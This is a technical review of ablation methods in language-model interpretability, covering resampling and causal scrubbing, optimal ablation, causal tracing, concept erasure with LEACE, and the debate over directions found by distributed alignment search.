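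Deleting a component can also change the answer when copying in its value from x′ does not. If a component contributes −2 on both inputs and the score on x is −1, copying leaves the score at −1, but deletion raises it to 1 and flips the answer. This component supplies a fixed offset that the decision depends on, but it doesn't distinguish x from x′.

The paper reports a similar difference between copying and deletion in a small transformer trained on a synthetic task. Copying one activation moved the score past that of the source prompt, while deleting the component left most answers right. The paper attributes this difference to redundancy, which explains the weak effect of deletion but not the overshoot. In the example above, copying brings the score to ½, well short of 2. In the additive model, copying overshoots only if the remaining components together favour the source's answer less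 on x′ than on x. Real transformers also break the theorem's central assumption, because changing a head alters the normalisation and the MLP block that follow it.

### The case for random draws

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) makes the best-known argument for resampling. It first notes that when researchers say a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the model ignores the output altogether, since then even replacing it with enormous numbers would do no harm. Later layers may still depend on the output staying within its typical range.

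A random draw matches that claim closely. It keeps the distribution of the component's activations and breaks only their connection to the current prompt. If the component contributes nothing relevant, performance should stay the same.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises three objections to replacing activations with zeros or averages. These values can lie outside the region where real activations fall. They can shift the output in an arbitrary direction, which helps or hurts depending on whether the output was already too low or too high. They also remove variation that the model may use.

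The third objection uses the example of a model trained with dropout that normally uses modules M1 and M2, but falls back on M3 and does almost as well if M2 outputs zero. Zeroing M2 makes it look irrelevant, while replacing its output with a random draw makes performance much worse. The appendix presents this as a reason to prefer resampling, because the model does use M2. By Li and Janson's standard, zeroing is the better measure, because the model can do nearly as well without M2 and the additional loss under the random draw comes from false information. Resampling suits testing the claim that a component's output is irrelevant to the model as it stands, but it is a poor measure of how much the model would lose without the component.

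#### Testing a whole explanation

Causal scrubbing applies random draws to an explanation of an entire computation. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what each one represents. Working back from the output, the algorithm then replaces activations in every way the explanation permits:

- If a part represents some property of the input, its activation may come from any prompt with the same value of that property.
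- If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation may come from any prompt at all.

If the S-Inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, their outputs should be interchangeable between any two prompts in which the first-named person does the giving. Wang and colleagues measured a drop for such an exchange, which would count against the idea that the heads carry only position.

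Redwood Research tested a hypothesis about how a small two-layer model performs induction, which means continuing a sequence it has seen before. A simple version of the hypothesis preserved 35% of the model's performance, and a more detailed version preserved 86%. On this scale, 100% is the model's original loss and 0% is its loss when the researchers shuffle its outputs against the labels.

Spoofing inflates the loss used as the zero point. The appendix notes that shuffled outputs have a higher loss than a calibrated guess made with no information. In the softened two-input classifier, where the correct label is always the favoured one, the loss is 0.01 originally, 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 after shuffling. A model with no information that predicted an even split would therefore recover about 70% of the performance. One of the method's developers later wrote that he had once thought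 he knew what its percentages meant but was now unsure.

#### One draw or several

When several components are irrelevant, the experimenter can take all their activations from one random prompt or draw a separate prompt for each. The appendix treats these as tests of slightly different claims. Separate draws break the correlations between components, so they test the stronger claim that those correlations don't matter either.

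The two options also supply different false evidence. With a single draw, all the replaced components carry values from the same other input, which can be strong evidence for that input's answer. With separate draws, one component may carry evidence that Alice is the giver and another that Carol is, so the evidence is weaker but contradictory. The choice matters most when an experimenter replaces everything outside a circuit.

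Separate draws can make an explanation look better than it is. If two components push the output in the same direction on the same inputs, drawing their values independently makes their sum vary less. If that variation was hurting the model, performance improves even though the explanation leaves out a real correlation.

#### The bias towards a particular wrong answer

The main objection to resampling is that each draw biases the model towards a particular wrong output. For example, replacing a copying head's output with its output on a prompt about David makes the model favour "David" over other names, which removing the head's information shouldn't do. An experimenter who uses only one draw per prompt may mistake this bias for a property of the component.

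Repeating the draw many times spreads the false support across many names and stabilizes the average logit difference. It doesn't remove the harm to the loss, because each run's confident error still raises the average loss. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and runs the model once. If the later computation is linear in the component, this gives the same output as averaging over the separate runs. If it isn't, the average activation may produce an output that no single draw would.

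### What stays hidden when both prompts share it

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe a different weakness of paired replacement. They trained transformers on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections and researchers can trace its role by hand.

One of their tasks requires the model to track the type of a variable. If the code sets `current` to an empty set, the model should later follow the name with `.add`, and if the code sets it to a string, with `+=`. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the variable's initial value.

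The model solves the task in two steps. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that indicates its type. When the name appears again at the end of the prompt, a second head uses it to find that token and copies the type to the final position. Without the first step, the second head couldn't match each type to its variable.

Yet the name is the same in both prompts of a pair. If the component that carries it has the same activation on x and x′, then

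M_A(x, A(x′)) = M_A(x, A(x)) = M(x)

Copying the activation within a pair changes nothing, so a paired search leaves the component out. Different pairs use different variable names, but the search never copies activations between pairs. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with paired copying, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

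Heimersheim and Nanda present the same property as an advantage. In their example, copying between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people and ignores those that only indicate that the answer is a country. This control helps find where a difference arises, but it is a defect when the researcher presents the result as a complete circuit. Following their advice to vary everything a proposed circuit uses would reveal the missing step, because some pairs would need different variable names.

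Gao and colleagues instead used averages over the model's training data, which do remove the variable's name. They concede that their circuits fail the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, and that random draws were much harder to satisfy than averages. They argue that an unnatural average matters only if the circuit depends on the averaged components, and that it should then hurt performance more often than help it. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruins performance, which guards against an average that leaves the real mechanism working outside the circuit. A random draw from another pair would also have exposed the name-copying step, but it would have given the model the wrong variable name to search for.

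## Optimal ablation: the constant that does least damage

An experimenter who writes in zeros, an average or another prompt's activation chooses the value without checking how the model responds to it. *Optimal ablation*, the method that Li and Janson propose, chooses the value by that response. Of all the constants that could replace component A, it uses the one with the lowest average loss over the task distribution:

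g(a) = E[D(M(X)‖M_A(X, a))]

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

The function g(a) is the ablation loss gap for the constant a. Li and Janson offer its minimum, g(a*), as their answer to how well the model could have done on the task without the component.

### Why no total ablation has a lower gap

A total ablation replaces A(x) with some value V, possibly random, that is independent of the input. Its gap is an average over prompts and over V. To compute it, fix V at one value v and average over prompts. Because V and the prompt are independent, fixing V doesn't make any prompt more or less likely, so the result is g(v), the gap for the constant v. Averaging over V then gives

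gap = E[g(V)] ≥ g(a*)

because an average can't be lower than the lowest value that g takes anywhere. In zero and mean ablation V never varies, and in resample ablation it is the activation on a random prompt, so the proof covers all three.

An older method can do as well as the optimal constant. In the softened two-input classifier, the mean already produces an even split, which increases the loss by 0.64 nats. For the component whose sign is irrelevant, the mean increases the loss by 4.50 nats, but a random draw doesn't increase it because every draw is −1 or +1. The optimal constant matches the better of these two methods in each case.

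The proof doesn't extend to partial ablation, where the replacement can carry information about x. For example, writing A(x) back in leaves the loss unchanged, and a counterfactual activation that still conveys part of the answer can raise the loss less than a* does.

### Fitting the constant

No formula gives a* for a transformer, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent:

1. Start with the component's average activation over the task.
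2. Run the original and the ablated model on a small batch of prompts and compute the average KL divergence between their predictions.
3. Compute how the divergence would change with each number in the constant, and move the constant a small step in the direction that lowers it. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat with new batches.

When they tested single components, they fitted a separate constant for each early token position and one shared constant for the late positions. Their version of mean ablation groups positions the same way.

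Mueller and colleagues also start at the mean. They take up to 1,000 steps with batches of 20 prompts, check the loss on separate prompts every 50 steps, and stop if it hasn't improved for 150 steps. They minimise the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task, whereas Li and Janson minimise the divergence from the original model's predictions, so the two procedures can produce different constants.

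The guarantee applies to the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. For example, the component whose sign is irrelevant has a mean of 0, the worst value between −1 and +1. Software usually assigns the absolute value a slope of zero at that point, so a search that started there would never move. In practice, a sample average is almost never exactly 0, and a search starting from 0.01 would move toward +1. When a search does stop before the minimum, the measured gap is too high. The gap measured with the fitted constant on fresh prompts is therefore an upper estimate of the optimal gap, apart from sampling error.

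### A test on 156 components

Li and Janson compared six methods on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. For each component, they divided the gap under optimal ablation by the gap under each of the other methods, then took the median ratio for each method across components. They also checked how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking under counterfactual ablation.

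| Method | Average gap (nats) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The average gap under counterfactual ablation is more than eight times the average under optimal ablation, although the median ratio of 88.9% suggests that the two methods nearly agree. Both figures can be right because most components hardly matter for the task. The median ratio counts every component equally, so it mostly reflects these components, while a few large gaps can dominate an average.

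Some invented numbers reproduce the pattern. Suppose 150 components each have a counterfactual gap of 0.001 nats and an optimal gap of 0.0009, while six others each have a counterfactual gap of 0.75 and an optimal gap of 0.07. The median ratio of optimal to counterfactual gap is then 90%, but the average gaps are about 0.0036 for optimal ablation and 0.030 for counterfactual ablation. In the real data, too, the two methods must differ most in absolute terms on a minority of components with large counterfactual gaps. The first MLP block, which stood out in Wang and colleagues' tests, is probably one of them.

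The averages also limit how large any one component's optimal gap can be. An average of 0.0035 nats over 156 components adds up to about 0.55 nats, and no gap is negative, so no single gap exceeds 0.55. The idealised IOI model's loss would rise by 0.69 nats without the information about which of the two names repeats. Removing one component from GPT-2 small therefore raises the loss by less than that, presumably because other components carry some of the same information.

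Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods, so they count its rank correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as evidence for their own method. The evidence is moderate, because counterfactual gaps also contain some spoofing and a rank correlation over 156 components depends heavily on the order of the many that barely affect the answer. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the gaps are the right size, and the two methods differ most in the sizes they give.

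### Factual recall: a fitted constant against random noise

Li and Janson also tried their method on *causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The experimenter corrupts the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model gives "Paris" a lower probability. Restoring the clean activations of a few layers may then bring part of that probability back. The score for those layers is

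share recovered = 1 − (shortfall after restoring) / (shortfall before restoring)

where the shortfall is how far the right answer's probability lies below its value in the clean run.

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was three times that of ordinary embeddings. This is a partial ablation. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead. They used GPT-2 XL, fitted on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest. The right answer's average probability was 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. These are their results for restoring five neighbouring layers at a time:

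| Activations restored | Share recovered, noise | Share recovered, constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers at the last token, highest value | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention layers at the last token, average for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP blocks at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLP blocks at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

Most layers appear to contribute a little with noise, but with the constant a few contribute a lot and most contribute almost nothing. The 42.6% came from attention layers 30 to 34, and layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% when restored alone. The last two rows of the table are relevant to Meng and colleagues' claim that the middle MLP blocks process facts mainly at the subject's last token. Restoring only that token achieves more than half the full effect with noise but less than a third with the constant,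 so the earlier subject tokens may matter more than they thought.

Part of the contrast in the first row could come from the fitting. Li and Janson chose the constant to minimise the shortfall after restoring, which favours a high share recovered, while nobody tuned the noise this way. But the fitting should also have raised the values for layers 15 to 23, which were lower than with noise. The tuning alone therefore probably doesn't explain the sharper localisation.

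A diagram of this experiment in Li and Janson's conference slides shows noise added to "Paris" in one version and the label "generic country" in the other. The label is informal, but a generic place still conveys that the sentence is about a place, so it is disputable whether this replacement removes the component's information.

### Is all of the excess loss spoofing?

Li and Janson argue that when a method replaces a component's output with a value independent of the prompt, any gap beyond that of the optimal constant is due to spoofing. Both replacements remove everything the component conveyed about the prompt, so the missing information can't explain the difference. By this measure, spoofing accounts for about 94% of the average gap under zero and resample ablation, and 91% under mean ablation.

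Pochinkov and colleagues also expect the choice of constant that replaces a neuron to affect only the added noise, not the loss from missing information. Their experiments on ordinary text also suggest that activations borrowed from other inputs do a lot of additional harm. With half of Mistral 7B's attention neurons ablated, accuracy was at least 48.0% with any of the three constants, but only 17.9% to 27.0% with borrowed activations. Generated text, the most natural of the three sources they tried, gave the lowest accuracy.

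#### Content that never varies within the task

The argument depends on defining deletion as the loss of information that distinguishes one prompt in the task from another. If zero ablation removes a head's fixed signal that a name comes next, many researchers would call that deleting information. It isn't deletion by Li and Janson's definition, because the signal is the same on every IOI prompt, and the optimal constant restores it.

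Li and Janson don't answer this objection directly, but they leave the padding token's activation in place as a structural part of the architecture, and they would presumably treat a fixed signal the same way. That is reasonable for explaining how the model chooses between John and Mary, but the optimal gap leaves out part of the explanation for why it outputs a name at all.

The objection can explain some of the excess under zero ablation, but much less under the other methods. A random draw from the task is a real activation from an IOI prompt, so it contains whatever the component conveys on all such prompts, except where cutting and padding misalign the tokens. Its average gap is still 16 times the optimal one. Mean ablation also preserves any constant content that later layers read linearly, and its gap is almost 12 times the optimal one.

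The size of the problem under zero ablation probably depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) took the 1% of units most involved in each of many grammatical rules and replaced their activations with either zeros or a mean. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, where mean activations are close to zero, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose mean activations are often far from zero. Li and Janson's 11.1% therefore comes from a model family in which zeros are an unusually bad choice, and the excess may well be smaller in other models.

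#### A constant that helps

A fitted constant might also act as a tuned bias, besides standing in for missing information. If the next layer computes Wa + b from activations a, fixing the j-th activation at c gives the same result as deleting that unit and changing the bias to b + cW_j, where W_j is the j-th column of W. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on making networks smaller, calls this a "bias-folding equivalence". An optimally ablated model is therefore the original model with the component removed and a newly trained bias.

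Suppose the model has a backup head that copies the right name whenever A writes a value above 5 and is otherwise inactive. A never writes such a value on its own. The fitted constant would be above 5 and the gap would be near zero, although the model relies on A for every prompt. That gap would correctly answer Li and Janson's question about the best the model could do without A, but it would understate how much the model depends on A in normal use.

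Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on a complex task, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. That argument is not very reassuring for IOI, because spare mechanisms do occur. Pochinkov and colleagues point to redundancy in the IOI circuit and in models trained without dropout.

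Li and Janson answer the objection better with an experiment. They kept random sets of 400 to 500 connections in GPT-2 small, ablated all the others and fitted the constants. The random sets had an average loss on IOI of 2.72 nats, against 0.18 for a circuit selected by their search. With means instead of fitted constants, their average loss was 4.53 nats, so fitting helped considerably but fell far short of restoring the behaviour. Constants alone evidently can't make arbitrary parts of the model perform the task. The experiment doesn't exclude the narrower worry that one constant activates one existing backup.

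#### Spoofing that remains at the optimum

Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal gap can also contain spoofing. In the earlier example with three answers, the border value loses 1.89 nats and the ideal hedge loses only 0.99, so nearly half of the loss at the border value is spoofing.

A constant that is neutral on average can be far from neutral on a particular prompt. Ahmad and colleagues measured this for mean ablation of heads 9.6 and 9.9 on a scale where 0 is halfway between a head's values on two paired prompts. The median position of the mean was within 0.03 of 0 for both heads. But for 40% of pairs with head 9.6, and 8% with head 9.9, the mean fell outside the range where their linear rule holds. A fitted constant is also one value for all prompts, so it presumably has the same problem to some degree.

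The excess loss over the optimal ablation gap is best described as avoidable, because the experimenter could have prevented it without giving the model any information about the current prompt. When the replacement values are random draws from the task, it seems right to call this excess spoofing. When they are zeros, some of the excess comes from removing a default that the component normally supplies.

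### Constants that depend on the task and on one another

Optimal ablation needs no paired prompts, so researchers can use it on tasks where counterfactuals are hard to construct. However, they must optimise a new constant for each task. A constant that suits IOI may convey that a name comes next, which would be false evidence on prompts where the next word is a verb. Even within a task, the best constant changes if some answers become more common.

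It also depends on what else the experimenter ablates. Suppose components A and B each output −1 on half the prompts and +1 on the other half, always with the same sign as each other, and the lead of the right answer is

4.6 × A × B

The lead is 4.6 on every prompt. If only A is ablated, any constant other than 0 helps on half the prompts but hurts more on the rest, so the best constant is 0 and the gap is 0.64 nats. The same is true of B. Setting both to 0 gives a lead of 0 and the same gap of 0.64 nats. But fitting the two constants jointly gives a = b = 1, which restores the lead of 4.6 and reduces the gap to 0. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so interactions of this kind are plausible in a transformer.

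This makes the method awkward for searches like ACDC, which test connections one at a time. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, and in principle every candidate circuit needs its own constants. They call this intractable, so they fit the circuit and the constants together. They also use one constant per component rather than one per connection, partly because separate constants might add to what the ablated model can compute. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) fits all constants jointly for each circuit it evaluates, whereas Mueller and colleagues compute them once per component and reuse them. Reuse takes less compute, but in the example above it would miss the solution that does no damage. Computational demands may also be one reason why simpler methods remain common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, discusses optimal ablation but uses zero ablation in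 its experiments and checks the results with mean ablation.

### Several prototype values

A small optimal gap indicates that one value of A would serve for the whole task. Li and Janson extend the idea to a component that sorts inputs into a few classes. The experimenter fits k constants, a₁ to a_k, and uses whichever gives the lowest loss on each prompt:

gap with k values = lowest possible E[minⱼ D(M(X)‖M_A(X, aⱼ))]

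If this gap is close to zero for a small k, the later layers need only the information about which of k classes the prompt belongs to. In the three-answer example, two values lower the gap from 1.89 nats to 0.42, because the experimenter can keep A's own output for the first answer and use a point on the border between the other two answers for both of them. With three values the gap is zero.

For k above 1 this is no longer a total ablation, because the choice of constant gives the model up to log k nats of information about the prompt. The experimenter also makes that choice after seeing the loss. A low gap therefore shows that k values are enough, but not that the component itself selects the right one for each prompt. Li and Janson propose the test without reporting an experiment.

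### Limiting information with noise

Optimal ablation removes all of a component's information about the prompt. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, developed a method that reduces the information gradually and learns how much each component needs. They replace each attention head's activation h with a mixture

λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the head's activations in the current batch. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the head works normally, and at 0 its output is pure noise, which makes this a total ablation. Only the weights are learned, while the noise follows from the activations.

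For a single number with a roughly Gaussian distribution, the mixture carries

½ log(1 + λ²/(1 − λ)²)

nats of information about the original value. That is 2.20 nats at λ = 0.9, 0.35 at λ = 0.5 and 0.006 at λ = 0.1. The mixture keeps the activation's average at every λ, so constant content that later layers read linearly survives, as it does under mean ablation.

Bian and colleagues train all the weights together to minimise the KL divergence from the original predictions plus a penalty on the information that passes through. The penalty follows the *information bottleneck* principle of keeping only as much information about an input as is needed to predict the output. After training, they keep the heads with the highest weights as the circuit. They apply the same procedure to connections.

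On IOI, the method recovered the heads of the known circuit better than ACDC and two other methods. On the greater-than task, it did worse than ACDC, and small circuits of heads also reproduced the behaviour less well. Bian and colleagues suggest that the many valid end years make that task harder to learn. When they selected connections instead of heads, their circuits did better than the alternatives on both tasks.

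These results support the method as a way to search for circuits, but they don't test whether noise removes information without supplying false evidence. Bian and colleagues scored the finished circuits by inserting activations from corrupted prompts, so the scores include the effect of any false evidence in those activations. Pure noise can also spoof, since a random draw may resemble the activation for some other answer. Li and Janson's proof implies that the best constant would do at least as well as the noise for any single component at λ = 0.

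## Ablating directions and sparse features

Replacing the whole output of an attention head changes every signal it carries. Wang and colleagues separated the token and position signals in the S-Inhibition heads by writing prompts that changed one signal and kept the other fixed. An experimenter can also look for the part of an activation that carries one signal and replace only that part.

A *direction* in activation space is a vector v of length 1. The dot product v·A(x) is the activation's coordinate along v. A single neuron is the special case where v has only one nonzero entry. A *subspace* consists of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions.

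To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts the old coordinate and writes in a new value c:

A′(x) = A(x) + [c − v·A(x)] v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Setting c to 0 gives zero ablation, v·μ gives mean ablation, and v·A(x′) copies the coordinate from another prompt. For a subspace, let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside it, I the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and a the replacement vector:

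A′(x) = (I − P) A(x) + P a

The distinction between deletion and spoofing also applies to ablating directions, but the rest of the activation may still carry copies of the information the experimenter removed.

### Projecting to zero or to the mean

When researchers "project out" a direction, they usually set its coordinate to zero. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, s and t, and the model chooses between "are" and "is" using

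lead of "are" = s + t − 5

Let s be 4 or 6 and t be −2 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. The 5 is a fixed bias that offsets the average of s.

| Activation (s, t) | Original lead | With s set to 0 | With s set to its mean, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2) | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| (6, −2) | −1 | −7 | −2 |
| (4, −2) | −3 | −7 | −2 |

Setting s to zero makes the model always answer "is", so the direction looks essential, but setting s to its mean changes no answers. The second result is a better guide to how the model distinguishes these inputs, because t alone determines every original answer. Zero is far below any value that s normally takes, and it acts as strong evidence for "is".

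### Deleting a grammatical concept

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a concept, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They then projected out the directions the classifier used, and repeated both steps until no new classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common class.

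A linear classifier could tell from BERT's activations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Deleting this information from the last layer changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0% to 94.2%. A concept that is easy to read from an activation may therefore play no part in the computation that follows.

Deleting part-of-speech information did much more damage, especially to words like "and", "of" and "a". When BERT had to fill in 12,700 masked determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb for 200 of them before the deletion and 3,982 afterwards. Elazar and colleagues point out that part of speech matters most for classes with few members. Knowing that a masked word is a conjunction leaves few options, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. The zeros may also have contributed. If BERT treats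 a zero along these directions as typical of nouns and verbs, the edit supplied false evidence as well as deleting information.

The method can also delete too much. For dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, it removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations. Word accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions alone lowered it to 12.3%.

#### Erasing a concept with a smaller edit

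*LEACE* (2023) introduced a more precise method of the same name, short for least-squares concept erasure. Its formula is

A′(x) = A(x) − W⁺PW [A(x) − μ]

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE is a form of mean ablation for concepts because the formula subtracts only a deviation from the mean, which leaves the average activation at μ.

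LEACE rests on the theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For the usual convex losses, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean activation. If all the means are equal, the classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess, which proves one direction of the theorem. Of all the edits that make the class means equal by multiplying the activations by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, for a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction from the rescaled activations.

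Later layers are nonlinear, however, and may still recover the concept. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for one class and is −1 or +1 equally often for the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the coordinate's absolute value separates them perfectly.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with both methods. The table gives word accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit.

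| What they removed | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, original method | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Concept, LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the concept for two of the three concepts, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses either concept. With LEACE, removing the concept always did more damage than removing random directions. But the drop for dependency labels shrank from 85 points to 7, so most of the original drop apparently came from losing other information.

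Random directions are a lenient control, though, because they may contain much less of an activation's squared length than the directions that separate grammatical classes. For dependency labels, LEACE removed 41 of 768 directions, and 41 random directions contain only about 5% of the squared length on average. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also ran a stricter check by supplying the correct labels again after the deletion and retraining the output layer. For dependency labels, accuracy rose to 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after the original method, so the original method had evidently removed information that the labels could not replace.

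### Setting a concept to its opposite

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues deliberately gave models false grammatical evidence. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb should agree with "skater", because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would choose "are", to agree with "officers".

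AlterRep starts with eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It replaces each coordinate c with 4|c| to mark the verb as inside a relative clause, or with −4|c| to mark it as outside. The factor of 4 strengthens the signal but can push coordinates well beyond their usual range.

They measured error as the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are". It was about 8% in unedited runs. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 points, and marking it as outside lowered it by up to 2. General damage is an unlikely explanation for the increase, although it could raise error because an output that favours neither verb has an error of 50%. Error didn't change significantly when both nouns called for the same verb form, and in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the verb as outside lowered error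 by up to 16 points. Edits along random directions didn't produce this pattern.

A linear classifier could predict clause membership from every layer of BERT, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such negative results, because later nonlinear layers may transform an edit in ways that a linear method can't account for.

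If cleanly deleting a concept raises the loss, the model needed that concept, but the increase doesn't show what it used the concept for. Reversal can show this when it produces the particular wrong verb that a grammatical rule predicts, because the model is then using the concept as the rule describes. As with any spoofing, the size of the effect of reversal doesn't measure how much worse the model would perform without the concept.

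### A direction that works through an unused pathway

Researchers can also search for a direction by its effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction such that replacing an activation's coordinate along it with the value from another prompt changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this replacement can produce the intended change even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

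Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first number varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third both varies with x and affects the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. Copying its coordinate from a run on 5 into a run on 1 adds 2 to each of the first two numbers. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The copied coordinate changes the output through the second number, even though only the first number made the coordinate differ between the runs.

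Ablating this direction is just as misleading. If the experimenter replaces the activation's component along it with a constant c, the second number becomes c/√2 − x/2 and the output becomes √2c, whatever x is. The third number still carries x, but the edited second number cancels it, so mean ablation appears to delete the input completely. Li and Janson's optimal ablation doesn't expose the problem either. Every constant gives a fixed output, so their method finds no avoidable loss to attribute to spoofing.

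#### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to IOI. The block computes 3,072 hidden numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation don't affect its output. The researchers copied activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the opening names. The table shows the percentage of the right name's lead that this removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

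| What they copied | Inside the MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| One direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, a direction counted as disconnected if it doesn't affect the queries of the three main name-copying heads. Inside the MLP block, one direction had a large effect although the whole activation had almost none, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. A direction with an even stronger effect existed after the block's weights were replaced with random ones, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the block learned anything about names.

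The block could contain two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions the next layer ignores, so a genuine distributed representation will often have a disconnected part.

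They also show that removing this part can make a genuine direction fail the test. In the toy network, the genuine direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the number that determines the output. Its part parallel to the output weights (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that shorter vector to copy from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By the same calculation, the misleading direction gives 2.6, so it scores better. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling the shortened vectors to length 1 would make the genuine direction look even worse, but both directions then give 5. The test therefore can't identify the genuine direction in this network. It can distinguish more directions in GPT-2, where the connected part has 768 dimensions instead of one.

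Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Copying along the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that halving the lead is a lot for one component, since three such components could together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just return the other prompt's answer. This is a strong objection to the factual-recall result, but it doesn't apply to IOI, where the test prompts used new names and templates.

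The two groups got nearly the same measurements on IOI and differ mainly over what to call them. The whole-block result matters most for explaining an ordinary run, because it implies that the MLP block isn't needed to carry the position of the names, unless two signals cancel inside it.

### Why zero suits most sparse features

The repetition feature in the dispute over head L12H3 came from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as

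A(x) ≈ b + z₁(x)d₁ + z₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dⱼ is a feature's direction, and zⱼ(x) is that feature's strength, which is never negative and usually zero. To ablate a feature, the experimenter runs the model on the reconstructed activation, runs it again with one zⱼ changed, and compares the two results.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained GPT-2 autoencoders with at most 64 of 3,072 features (about 2%) active on any token. Most activations that later layers receive therefore lack any given feature, so zero usually works as an off state for features, whereas attention heads have no off state.

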